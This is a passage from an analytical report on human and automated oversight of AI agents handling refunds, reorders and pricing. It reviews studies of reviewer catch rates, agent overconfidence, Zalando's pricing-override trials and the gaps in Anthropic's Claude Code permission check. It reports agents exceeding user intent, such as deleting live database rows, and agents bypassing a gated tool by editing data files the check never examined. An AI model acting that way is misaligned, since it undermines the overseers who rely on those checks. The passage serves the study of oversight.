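Turan's software scores actions by how dangerous they look. A firm with years of records can also measure how predictable each step has been. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, do this with a public log of a multinational company's purchasing, which covers 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events, from the creation of an order to the payment of the invoice. Of these models, theirs is the closest to stock reorders.

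They sort every moment in the log into a state, which combines the latest event, the type of item, whether the invoice must be checked against a goods receipt, the value of the order, and whether a person or a system acted. This gives 668 states. For each one they count how often each possible next step followed. The agent must escalate if any of three conditions holds:

- The state occurs fewer than 50 times in the log.
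- The next step is too unpredictable, as measured by entropy. Two equally likely next steps have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits.
- The typical value at stake is above a limit.

With the entropy limit at 2 bits, the agent could take 72.2% of steps alone, but only 49.6% of cases would run from start to finish without a person. At 1.5 bits, the shares are 53.3% and 7.1%. The share of cases is lower because a single uncertain step brings in a person. A firm told that its agent handles most steps alone may therefore be surprised by how many orders still wait for someone.

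The cost of oversight per case is

**c_A × E[T] + (c_H − c_A) × Σ D(s)G(s)**

Here c_A is the cost of an automatic decision, c_H is the cost of one that goes to a person, and E[T] is the expected number of decisions in a case. D(s) is the expected number of times a case passes through state s, and G(s) is 1 if the agent must escalate there and 0 otherwise. The sum is the expected number of escalations. Pal and Bhattacharya also add a penalty for each expected mistake in the steps the agent takes alone.

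To test their predictions, they made all their estimates from the earliest 80% of cases, then ran a simulated agent on the remaining 50,347. When the agent did not have to escalate, it chose the most common next step for the current state.

| Entropy limit | Automatic steps correct: predicted / actual | Cases with no wrong automatic step: predicted / actual | Escalations per case |
|---|---|---|---|
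| 1.5 bits | 72.1% / 68.4% | 52.0% / 55.6% | 3.02 |
| 2 bits | 67.5% / 63.7% | 40.4% / 49.6% | 2.26 |
| 2.25 bits | 65.4% / 61.5% | 35.4% / 45.2% | 1.90 |

The predictions for single steps were too high by 3.4 percentage points on average, which is close enough to be useful. The predictions for whole cases were too low because they were calculated as if each step were independent, while a case that has followed the usual route tends to stay on it.

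Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2 bits avoids 0.76 escalations per case but adds about 0.4 wrong steps. If an escalation costs $2.50 more than an automatic step, the higher limit saves money only when a wrong step costs less than about $5. Purchasing errors usually cost more than that, so raising the limit would rarely be worthwhile for this simple agent.

"Correct" here means the agent chose the step that came next in the log, so an equally good alternative counts as an error and a repeated old mistake counts as a success. The test also counts every escalated step as correct and assumes that someone is always free to take it. At 2.26 escalations per case, a reviewer who can handle 20 requests an hour would fall behind at nine cases an hour. The test didn't use a live agent, so the method is best for finding candidates for automation before a trial. In the test data, for example, 33 states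 with an entropy between 1.5 and 2 bits account for only 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases pass through at least one of them. Making the agent reliable in those states would remove a wait from most orders.

### Choosing which actions to review

When reviewers can't check every action that deserves a check, the shop has to rank the actions. The right measure is the expected net benefit of a review, which is the loss it prevents minus its costs, as in the break-even formula. Suppose a reviewer has time for two of the five invented actions below, and each review costs the same.

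| Proposed action | Loss if wrong | Chance it is wrong | Chance the reviewer catches it | Loss that review prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for a parcel recorded as lost | $400 | 0.5% | 50% | $1.00 |
| Refund with a photo of a different model | $80 | 15% | 80% | $9.60 |
| Refund with a convincing forged receipt | $200 | 20% | 5% | $2.00 |
| Refund for a chipped mug | $12 | 40% | 50% | $2.40 |
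| Reorder of coffee filters | $300 | 6% | 60% | $10.80 |

Reviewing the two largest losses prevents $11.80 on average. Reviewing the two actions the agent is least sure of prevents only $4.40, because an error in one would lose little money and the reviewer can't detect an error in the other. Ranking by expected loss (p × L) puts the forged receipt first and prevents $12.80. Ranking by the last column selects the reorder and the mismatched photo and prevents $20.40.

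If some reviews take longer than others, the shop should rank them by benefit per minute. A 15-minute check of the reorder saves 72 cents a minute, while a three-minute check of the photo saves $3.20 a minute, so the photo should come first. If the lowest-ranked review that fits into the day still prevents $8 of loss and costs $2.90, the shop should pay for more reviewer time.

Researchers call this problem learning to defer: training software to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argued that the software should consider the person's likely error on each case as well as its own. They tested the idea on retinal photographs that doctors check for damage caused by diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of cases and the algorithm on 4%. Dividing the cases between them reduced the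 rate to about 3.5%, partly because doctors could spend the time saved on easy cases on harder ones. A reviewer who makes more errors than the agent on average can therefore still be worth consulting on some cases.

*A new perspective on classification* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) proves that the best plan for a fixed or uncertain number of investigators is to work down a list of cases sorted by expected reward. The paper compares ways of producing the list on 14 business datasets, including three on fraud. Software trained to rank cases by payoff had an average expected-profit score of 0.36, against 0.25 for software trained to rank them by likelihood alone. The likelihood ranking had more true positives near the top, but they were worth less.

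Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) also account for differences between reviewers in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Their software estimates how likely each of nine fraud analysts is to be right about a suspicious application for a bank account. It then assigns cases in batches, within each analyst's capacity, to minimise the expected cost of errors. They report an average cost reduction of 8.4%, and their method was clearly better than the main competing one in five of six scenarios. In one of these, the cost per 100 alerts was equivalent to 3.4 missed frauds, compared with 4.0 for random assignment and 4.6 for software alone.

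The analysts and the applications were synthetic, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a real team. In the sixth scenario, the estimates of which analyst would be right were no better than chance, and the method did about as well as random assignment. Alves and colleagues point out that an analyst who gets all the hard cases will look worse than the others. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would also show whether anyone's catch rate has changed.

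### When the agent's confidence is wrong

All of these rankings need a probability that each action is wrong, and the obvious source is the agent itself. Its estimates have to be calibrated, meaning they match the actual error rates, and they have to differ between good and bad actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that giving every case the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reviewer choose which cases to check.

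Agents tend to be overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded at 22% of tasks predicted a 77% success rate. Asking an agent to look for bugs in its work gave the best calibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that confidence exceeded the success rate under all three methods it tested, though the scores were still useful for ranking.

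When every mistake costs the same, an agent can rank cases correctly for review even if its error probabilities are wrong, as long as they are in the right order. When losses differ, the right order may not be enough. Suppose an agent reports a 10% chance of error on an $80 refund and a 4% chance on a $150 refund. The expected losses are $8 and $6, so the smaller refund goes to the reviewer first. If the true chances are 20% and 15%, the expected losses are $16 and $22.50, and the larger refund should have gone first.

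Errors that differ between types of work are worse. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight language models on records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. They inferred each model's belief about its own accuracy from how often it chose to escalate. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an inferred belief of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments. If a shop's agent similarly underestimated its accuracy on refunds and overestimated it on prices, reviewers would spend their time on refunds that were fine while bad prices went live.

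The models also had different thresholds for acting. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its accuracy was above about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, needed about 91%. Switching to a model with a higher threshold can therefore suddenly overload a review queue, for example by raising requests from 18 to 21 an hour when the reviewer can handle only 20.

Telling a model how bad mistakes are helps only partly. A model can easily be taught to weigh mistakes against escalations, but it also needs a trustworthy estimate of how likely it is to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, so the right rule was to escalate when the chance of being right was below 75%. With this information and more time to reason, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. A smaller model that they trained to do the calculation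 was right almost every time, but only when the prompt included an accuracy figure. Without one, it made up figures and was right about 84% of the time.

A business can estimate that probability from its own records. For each type of action, it can group past cases by the agent's stated confidence, check a sample from each group, and use the observed error rate instead of the agent's figure. The sample has to include actions the agent was sure about, because a business that reviews only escalated cases never learns how often the agent is wrong when it is confident. Lykouris and Weng address this by reserving some reviews for posts chosen mainly to help the software learn, with at most one such post waiting at a time so that these reviews don't crowd out urgent work.

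## Experiments on whether people catch an agent's bad actions

The refund example assumed that a reviewer catches half of the wrong refunds, and Turan assumed a curve for how quickly reviewers tire. Researchers have begun to measure both. In their experiments, people caught between 5% and about 60% of bad actions. Most participants supervised agents that write software or browse the web, so the results don't apply directly to a shop.

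### One dangerous command among routine requests

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code used to ask the user to approve these commands by default. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several paid plans to "auto mode", in which a separate model checks the commands and blocks the risky ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the evidence for the change.

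Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

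Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column matters to a firm that already has an automatic check and is deciding whether to add a person. The check missed 116 commands, and people caught 6 of them, about 5%. People caught 15% of the commands that the check also caught, so the two tended to miss the same things. If a shop's reviewer added as little to an automatic refund check, and the other values from the refund example stayed the same, the reviewer would be worth paying for only on refunds above about $25,000. The earlier calculation gave about $407 because it assumed that the person catches half of what the check misses.

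The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. In the refund example, the testers' decline would raise the break-even loss from about $850 to about $2,900 within one session. Both of their rates are also below 20%, the minimum catch rate in Turan's model.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, not from following the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the command's timing was randomized. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

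More seriously, Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the check blocked harmless commands in this experiment. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's requests to run a single action. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, their d′ was about 0.8, compared with 2.1 for the strict refund reviewer described earlier. People who do not read most of the prompts would probably score about that low.

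### What the usage data add

The 3% rejection rate alone can't show that many users approve by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign of this. If one command in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Users' 39% rejection rate for plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before starting, is more telling because it shows that they are clearly willing to say no. But it doesn't measure how often they catch harmful actions either, because users reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different design.

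Many users also turn off approval prompts for some or all actions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and in 80 of them the user had let actions through without review. If a shop's staff can click "always allow" on refunds, people may be reviewing far fewer refunds than the manager believes.

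Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

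This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each group had 63 seriously harmful sessions in every 100,000, but the software flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though neither method was safer. Other biases could favor manual approval, since the automated check lets the agent work unattended for longer, giving it more chances to do damage. Without the session totals, nobody outside Anthropic can tell which effect is larger.

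### Objections to the experiment

The testers had nothing at stake, because approving a destructive command in a throwaway environment harms nobody. They may also have reasoned that the environment existed to be broken. People looking after their own code or their employer's money would probably catch more than 13.6%. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. It is hard to say how these effects balance, but reviewers with something at stake would have to catch more than six times as many commands as the testers did to match the automated check.

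Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that stops less often gets more work done. It does not say how it chose the dangerous commands, or whether it had tuned the check on similar ones. Its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more guarded. The post reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. With so few harmful cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes in the post that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. In August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

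In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. He noted that auto mode's check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

### Other tests of the automated check

Anthropic commissioned two outside evaluations. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check on synthetic attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to mislead the agent through material it read, and none succeeded with the check on. With the check off, the average success rate against the same models was 0.09%. Nearly all of the protection in that test therefore came from the agent itself, so the result is weak evidence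 of how well the check works.

Researchers outside the company found much larger gaps. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests whose scope was easy to misjudge, such as one to cancel "my stale job" when other people's jobs had similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. The check let through 81% of the unsafe ones, partly because it never examined edits to files inside the project folder, which made up over a third of all the actions. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

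Ji and colleagues stress that these figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested the check in or before April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened it. The unexamined edits are still a concern for retailers. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the underlying data file instead, and the check didn't examine those edits. A pricing agent that can write directly to the price list could likewise bypass a gate on its "change price" tool without any intent to evade it.

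Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, compared Anthropic's check with a system of their own called Caper. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then gives a language model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay, and if not, Caper undoes them. Both systems used the same agent and the same OpenAI model as the approver. On 682 coding tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with Anthropic's check and 10.0% with Caper in its place. On another 102 tasks, the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, and the shares were 62.7% and 6.9%. (Wu and colleagues built the second set of tasks as well as Caper, which may favour their system.)

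Anthropic's check missed between a tenth and four-fifths of the bad actions, depending on the test. It did well when the danger was plain from the command itself, but poorly when it depended on what the user had meant or on something outside the text. A wrong refund is usually of the second kind, because "Refund $60 to this customer" looks the same whether or not the blender was broken.

### Reviewers who had more time

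*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In one study, participants supervised an agent on three tasks at once, with a running log of its steps, summaries and screenshots. Together they got a pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, a recipe list in 5 of 10, and a comparison of aquarium ticket prices in 10 of 12. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Half of those participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. In the one failed pizza order, which is closer to shop work, the participant believed the log's record of three added items, although the browser showed only two.

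Another study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

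The last study compared the ordinary log with a new interface built around the checklist. Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the log and 77% with the new interface. When they found an error, they took an average of 271 seconds with the log and 230 with the new interface. When they missed one, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the log. With 12 participants, all of these differences are uncertain.

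The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the old log and 13 of 24 with the new interface. Accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected two correct answers with the log and none with the new interface. The redesign made reviewers faster and more confident but did not help them catch more errors.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Of these, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones.

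| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad items shown to each | Bad items caught | Good items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, single commands | 1,053 | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, ordinary log | 12 | 2 of 4 | 54% | 8% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new interface | 12 | 2 of 4 | 54% | 0% |

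The most obvious difference between the first row and the others is how often something was wrong. People who find a problem in every second or third item have a reason to keep looking. This is only a likely explanation, because the experiments differ in many other ways, but it matters for refunds, where perhaps one in fifty is wrong.

Yan's result also depends on what counts as an error. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for the call. Many of them may have liked the idea rather than missed an error. In a shop, the refund policy can settle whether a refund is an error, at least in principle.

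### Older evidence on machine advice

Psychologists and economists studied how people use machine advice well before anyone had to approve an agent's actions. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The teams did beat people working without AI, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as teams doing worse than either alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. A shop that adds a mediocre reviewer to a good refund agent would therefore probably get worse results than the agent alone.

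Dell'Acqua's experiment with 181 professional recruiters, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, points to one cause. Each recruiter assessed 44 CVs with advice from an AI whose quality was randomly assigned. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and judged them less accurately than those with the worse one. If refund reviewers behave the same way, improving the agent makes the gate less valuable, both because there are fewer errors to catch and because the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

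To test human oversight, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one. Discrimination is hard to see in a single decision because any one applicant could have been rejected for a good reason. The misread refund policy described earlier is hard to see for the same reason.

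In these experiments, people made decisions with advice from a machine and had no requests waiting for their approval. The results are therefore better evidence about whether people think independently of a machine than about how long they stay alert while reviewing a queue of approval requests.

### What might raise the catch rate

The most popular remedy is to send people fewer approval requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft told a US government consultation that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports this for long sessions, but Yan found no benefit in a short one. In Yan's second group of 44 people, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 unrequested ones. The participants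 blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no more than the people who reviewed all 18 actions.

A third group in Yan's experiment did worse with fewer requests. These 35 people wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. When asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test this. The result suggests that people do not necessarily review more carefully when they get fewer requests, but the comparison is not fully randomised because Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended.

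The 39% rejection rate offers some support for reviewing whole plans instead of single actions. Adobe takes a similar approach, according to Anthropic. Its agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries under the automated check, and engineers review the finished changes. But neither example shows that people catch more errors this way. A plan can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the job, but not that it will make a mistake while carrying the job out. For example, a manager might sensibly approve a plan to refund everyone affected by a late delivery, but would still need a check that the refund list contains only those customers. Mitchell and colleagues note in their review of the research that experienced developers nevertheless treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

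Giving approvers independent information has the strongest experimental support, although the evidence comes from software approvers. Wu and colleagues found that a model shown the full conversation between user and agent let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of otherwise identical safe ones. When the model also saw what the command had done, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. A prediction of the effects, written by the same model, reduced the harm but left the false blocks at 61.8%. A weaker approver gained less from seeing the actual effects, which did not make up for its poor judgment. Its false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but it let slightly more harm through than before.

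The evidence for human reviewers is more indirect. In 31 of the 290 reports of file damage, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so no reviewer could have made an informed decision from it. The new interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested offered more explanation, but much of it was based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. That may be why the interface raised reviewers' confidence without raising their catch rate. For a refund, independent information means the courier's delivery record or the warehouse's scan of the returned item, not the agent's summary of the customer's complaint.

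Extra time seems to help only when the material under review contains the information needed to spot a problem. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action and blocked most of the unrequested ones, because a line such as "buy a $25 lounge pass" contained all the information they needed. The people who checked web research spent about four minutes on each answer and missed almost half of the errors. In the test of three summaries, the checklist took the longest and had the highest catch rate, but the flowchart took longer than the text summary and had a lower catch rate.

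The effect of responsibility for the outcome has the least evidence behind it, although critics of Anthropic's experiment raise it most often. Neither Anthropic, Yan nor Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared reviewers who would face consequences for a mistake with reviewers who would not. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. These ideas are sensible but still need testing on people who approve agents' actions.

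### A person who approves refunds

A refund clerk has some advantages over Anthropic's testers. Reviewing is the clerk's job, whereas the testers were trying to finish a piece of software and the prompts interrupted them. The clerk also sees the same kind of request all day and can learn what a bad one looks like. But a wrong refund is harder to spot than the obviously dangerous command the testers had to catch, because it usually looks correct. The clerk also gets through fifty requests by mid-morning, and errors are rare in both settings.

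These experiments don't give a catch rate that a shop can use. With the costs in the refund example, a catch rate of 60% would make review worthwhile for refunds above about $240, while a rate of 5% would make it worthwhile only above about $2,900. A shop can estimate its own clerks' rate by planting wrong refunds in the queue, as suggested earlier. Thirty over a few weeks would be enough for a rough estimate, as long as the software blocks payment on them whatever the clerk decides. A clerk with a true catch rate of 50% would stop between 10 and 20 of the 30 about 95% of the time, and one with a rate of 13.6% would rarely stop more than 8.

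The planted refunds should include some that the clerk can identify as bad only by checking the delivery record, and the shop should randomize whether each one appears early or late in a shift. The shop can then run an automatic check on the same 30 refunds and count how many the clerk catches that the check misses. If that number is close to zero, as it was for the testers, the shop has little reason to pay for both the clerk's review and the automatic check.

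## Field experiments on people overriding automated prices

A shop can measure how often its clerks notice mistakes by planting wrong refunds in their queue. When a manager overrides a price, the quality of the price the manager chooses matters too, and several firms have let researchers study this on live prices. Some overrides lost money and others clearly made money, and in the largest tests software could partly predict which would do so.

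### How Zalando sets a discount

The largest tests took place at Zalando, an online fashion retailer that serves more than 50 million customers a year. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zalando sets prices. Each product starts at full price, and an algorithm later begins to choose a discount between 0% and 70%. Every week, a forecasting model predicts demand for the product in each country at 15 possible discounts. A second program then picks the discounts that should earn the most profit, given a revenue target and the stock available. It must stay within fixed limits, such as a maximum discount and a maximum change from week to week.

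The algorithm's price applies unless a category manager changes it, so this is automation within limits, combined with a right to override. Each manager follows one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and usually once a week proposes new discounts for products where the algorithm seems to have missed something. An override can only lower a price, and it applies the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm treats each country separately.

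Other employees, the pricing managers, then approve or reject the proposed overrides for their country in batches, so a single decision can cover thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounting suits the country's plans, not the individual prices. Zalando requires this approval for prices that employees propose, but not for the algorithm's prices.

Overrides made up about 7% of daily prices during the study, and the overridden products brought in 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. They earned about half as much profit per euro of revenue as the whole range. This doesn't show that the overrides were bad, because managers often discount products that are already selling poorly. Zalando had to block some overrides at random to measure their effect.

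### Blocking the overrides that looked worst

Zalando limited the risk of its first experiment by using only overrides that it expected to do badly. Its software predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, and ranked the overrides by the difference. The experiment covered the bottom half of this ranking in 12 countries, a total of 124,923 product-country pairs. A coat on sale in five countries counts as five pairs.

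Zalando randomly assigned groups of similar products rather than individual products, because a discount on one coat takes sales from similar coats. For 15 days, the category managers' overrides took effect as usual in half of the groups, and Zalando discarded them in the other half. The managers didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't adjust their overrides in response.

Blocking the overrides raised prices by about 36% (an estimated change of 0.305 in the logarithm of the price). Unit sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, while profit rose by 237%.

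Huelden and colleagues calculate that last figure by dividing the change in profit by the size of the profit or loss the same products would have made without the block. A rise of 237% therefore means the products earned €33.70 if they would otherwise have earned €10, but €13.70 if they would otherwise have lost €10.

The paper gives no amounts in euros, but its other results suggest that the products were losing money. Huelden and colleagues split the overrides into a worse and a less bad half. Without the block, one half would have made a profit and the other a loss. The published ratios imply that the worse half had far more money at stake. If the loss was in that half, which seems likely, the managers' prices were losing money overall, and blocking them turned each euro of loss into about €1.37 of profit. These results don't mean that Zalando could more than triple its profit by ignoring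 its managers.

One likely reason for the poor results is that managers set uniform discounts across countries. A winter coat may need 40% off in a mild country and only 10% off in a cold one, so a manager who chooses 30% for both gets both wrong. When the overrides were blocked, discounts on the same product varied more between countries. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because removing uniform discounts would increase the variation whether or not it raised profit.

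### Blocking every override

The second experiment ran for 13 days and covered the whole range of 650,000 products in eight countries, or about five million product-country pairs. This time Zalando blocked all overrides in the treated group, however promising they looked. Managers had proposed and approved overrides for about 7% of the pairs. The table compares the effect of blocking on those products with the result of the first experiment.

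| Effect of blocking on | First experiment: overrides predicted to be worst | Second experiment: all approved overrides | Second experiment: worse half | Second experiment: better half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% | +14% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% | −27% | −50% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | +237% | −13% (not significant) | +10.5% (not significant) | −32% |

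Blocking all overrides had no statistically significant effect on profit, but the 95% interval was wide, from a 29% fall to a 4% rise. The managers' overrides may therefore have added substantially to profit on these products, and are unlikely to have reduced it by much.

The average also combines two different effects. Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit by 32%, with an interval from 11% to 54%, so those overrides were making money for Zalando. Blocking the worse half may have helped a little. The pricing managers had already approved all of these overrides in batches, but they checked only totals, so they could hardly have separated the good prices from the bad.

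The two experiments agree less well than Huelden and colleagues suggest. The worse half of the overrides in the second experiment corresponds to the kind tested in the first, yet blocking them raised profit by only 10.5%, compared with 237% in the first. Huelden and colleagues attribute the second result's lack of significance to its smaller sample. But the interval for that estimate ends at about 30%, so chance alone can't explain the gap. Prices rose more without overrides in the first experiment, which suggests that those overrides were deeper discounts. A base close to zero can also inflate any percentage, and the experiments took place in different countries and at different times. A retailer should probably trust the direction of the first result but not its size.

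Both trials were also short for a business that has to clear its stock every season. Suppose a jacket cost Zalando €40 and a manager sells it for €35 this week. The trial's results include the €5 loss. But if the jacket would otherwise have stayed unsold until the end of the season and then gone for €20, the manager has saved €15, which the results of a two-week trial leave out. Blocking discounts left far more goods unsold, and Huelden and colleagues did not track what happened to those goods. The results probably make the managers' decisions look worse than they were, since some of their discounts were attempts to correct overstocking.

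The algorithm also reacted to the block, which complicates the results. Prices across the whole treated group fell by 0.3%, although the block raised the prices of the overridden products. Huelden and colleagues believe the algorithm was balancing the overall price level by discounting other products slightly more. A shop that tests overrides should therefore measure profit on its full range as well as on the products managers touched. At Zalando, profit on the full range was 3.6% lower with the overrides blocked, again not a significant difference.

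Three of the four people who wrote the paper work for Zalando, and they publish only relative effects, so outsiders can't check what the overrides were worth. The company may well have liked a result that let it keep both its algorithm and its managers. Still, this is much better evidence than most on the subject, because the trials were large and randomized and the managers didn't know about them.

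### Filtering overrides instead of forbidding them

The figures from the second experiment allow a rough comparison of policies. If the overridden products earn €100 when Zalando allows every override, they would earn about €87 with all overrides blocked and about €105 with only the worse half blocked. The last figure could easily be off by a few euros, but nearly all of the advantage of blocking half rather than all comes from keeping the good overrides, and the evidence for that part is solid.

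The gain over letting every override through is modest. Overridden products account for 7% of profit, so a 5% improvement on them adds about a third of one percent to the company's total profit. But it takes very little extra work, because Zalando's software already computes the score used to sort the overrides.

The score's success is surprising because it comes from the company's own forecasts, and the algorithm should already have picked the discount with the highest forecast profit. Huelden and colleagues think the fixed bounds on the algorithm explain this. For example, the forecast profit may be highest at 40% off when the rules limit the algorithm to 20% that week. A category manager can choose 40%, and if the forecast profit is higher there, the override is probably a good one. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

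If they are right, the bound is a good place to require a person's approval. Suppose the pricing agent may change a price by at most 10% and recommends cutting the $40 kettle to $34, a drop of 15%. It can set the price at $36 immediately and ask the manager to approve the other $2. The manager may have information the agent lacks, for example that the rival is only clearing an old model. Most of the change then happens without delay, and the manager reviews only the part where a person is most likely to add something.

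The manager can also use their knowledge to set the bound itself. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) models an analyst who draws on experience that conflicts with an algorithm's recommendations to set a guardrail around its decisions. The analyst makes one judgement instead of thousands. But a bound set in January can't account for a trend that a category manager notices in March, and such knowledge is the main reason Zalando gives people a right to override.

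Zalando's trials don't show how well managers would catch the worst pricing errors. If the algorithm had listed a €40 item at €4, a category manager couldn't have corrected it with an override, because overrides can only lower prices. Zalando relies on caps on weekly price changes and discounts to prevent such errors, and the experiments left those caps in place.

### A model of the salesperson

*Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, reports an experiment in which an algorithm corrected people, whereas at Zalando people correct an algorithm. The experiment took place at an American retailer that sells aluminium and steel to industrial customers. When a customer such as a machine shop asks for a quote, a salesperson names a price, and the customer accepts or rejects it. The salesperson may charge more after hearing on the phone that the order is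 urgent, but may also charge more or less for no good reason, such as having lost an order that morning.

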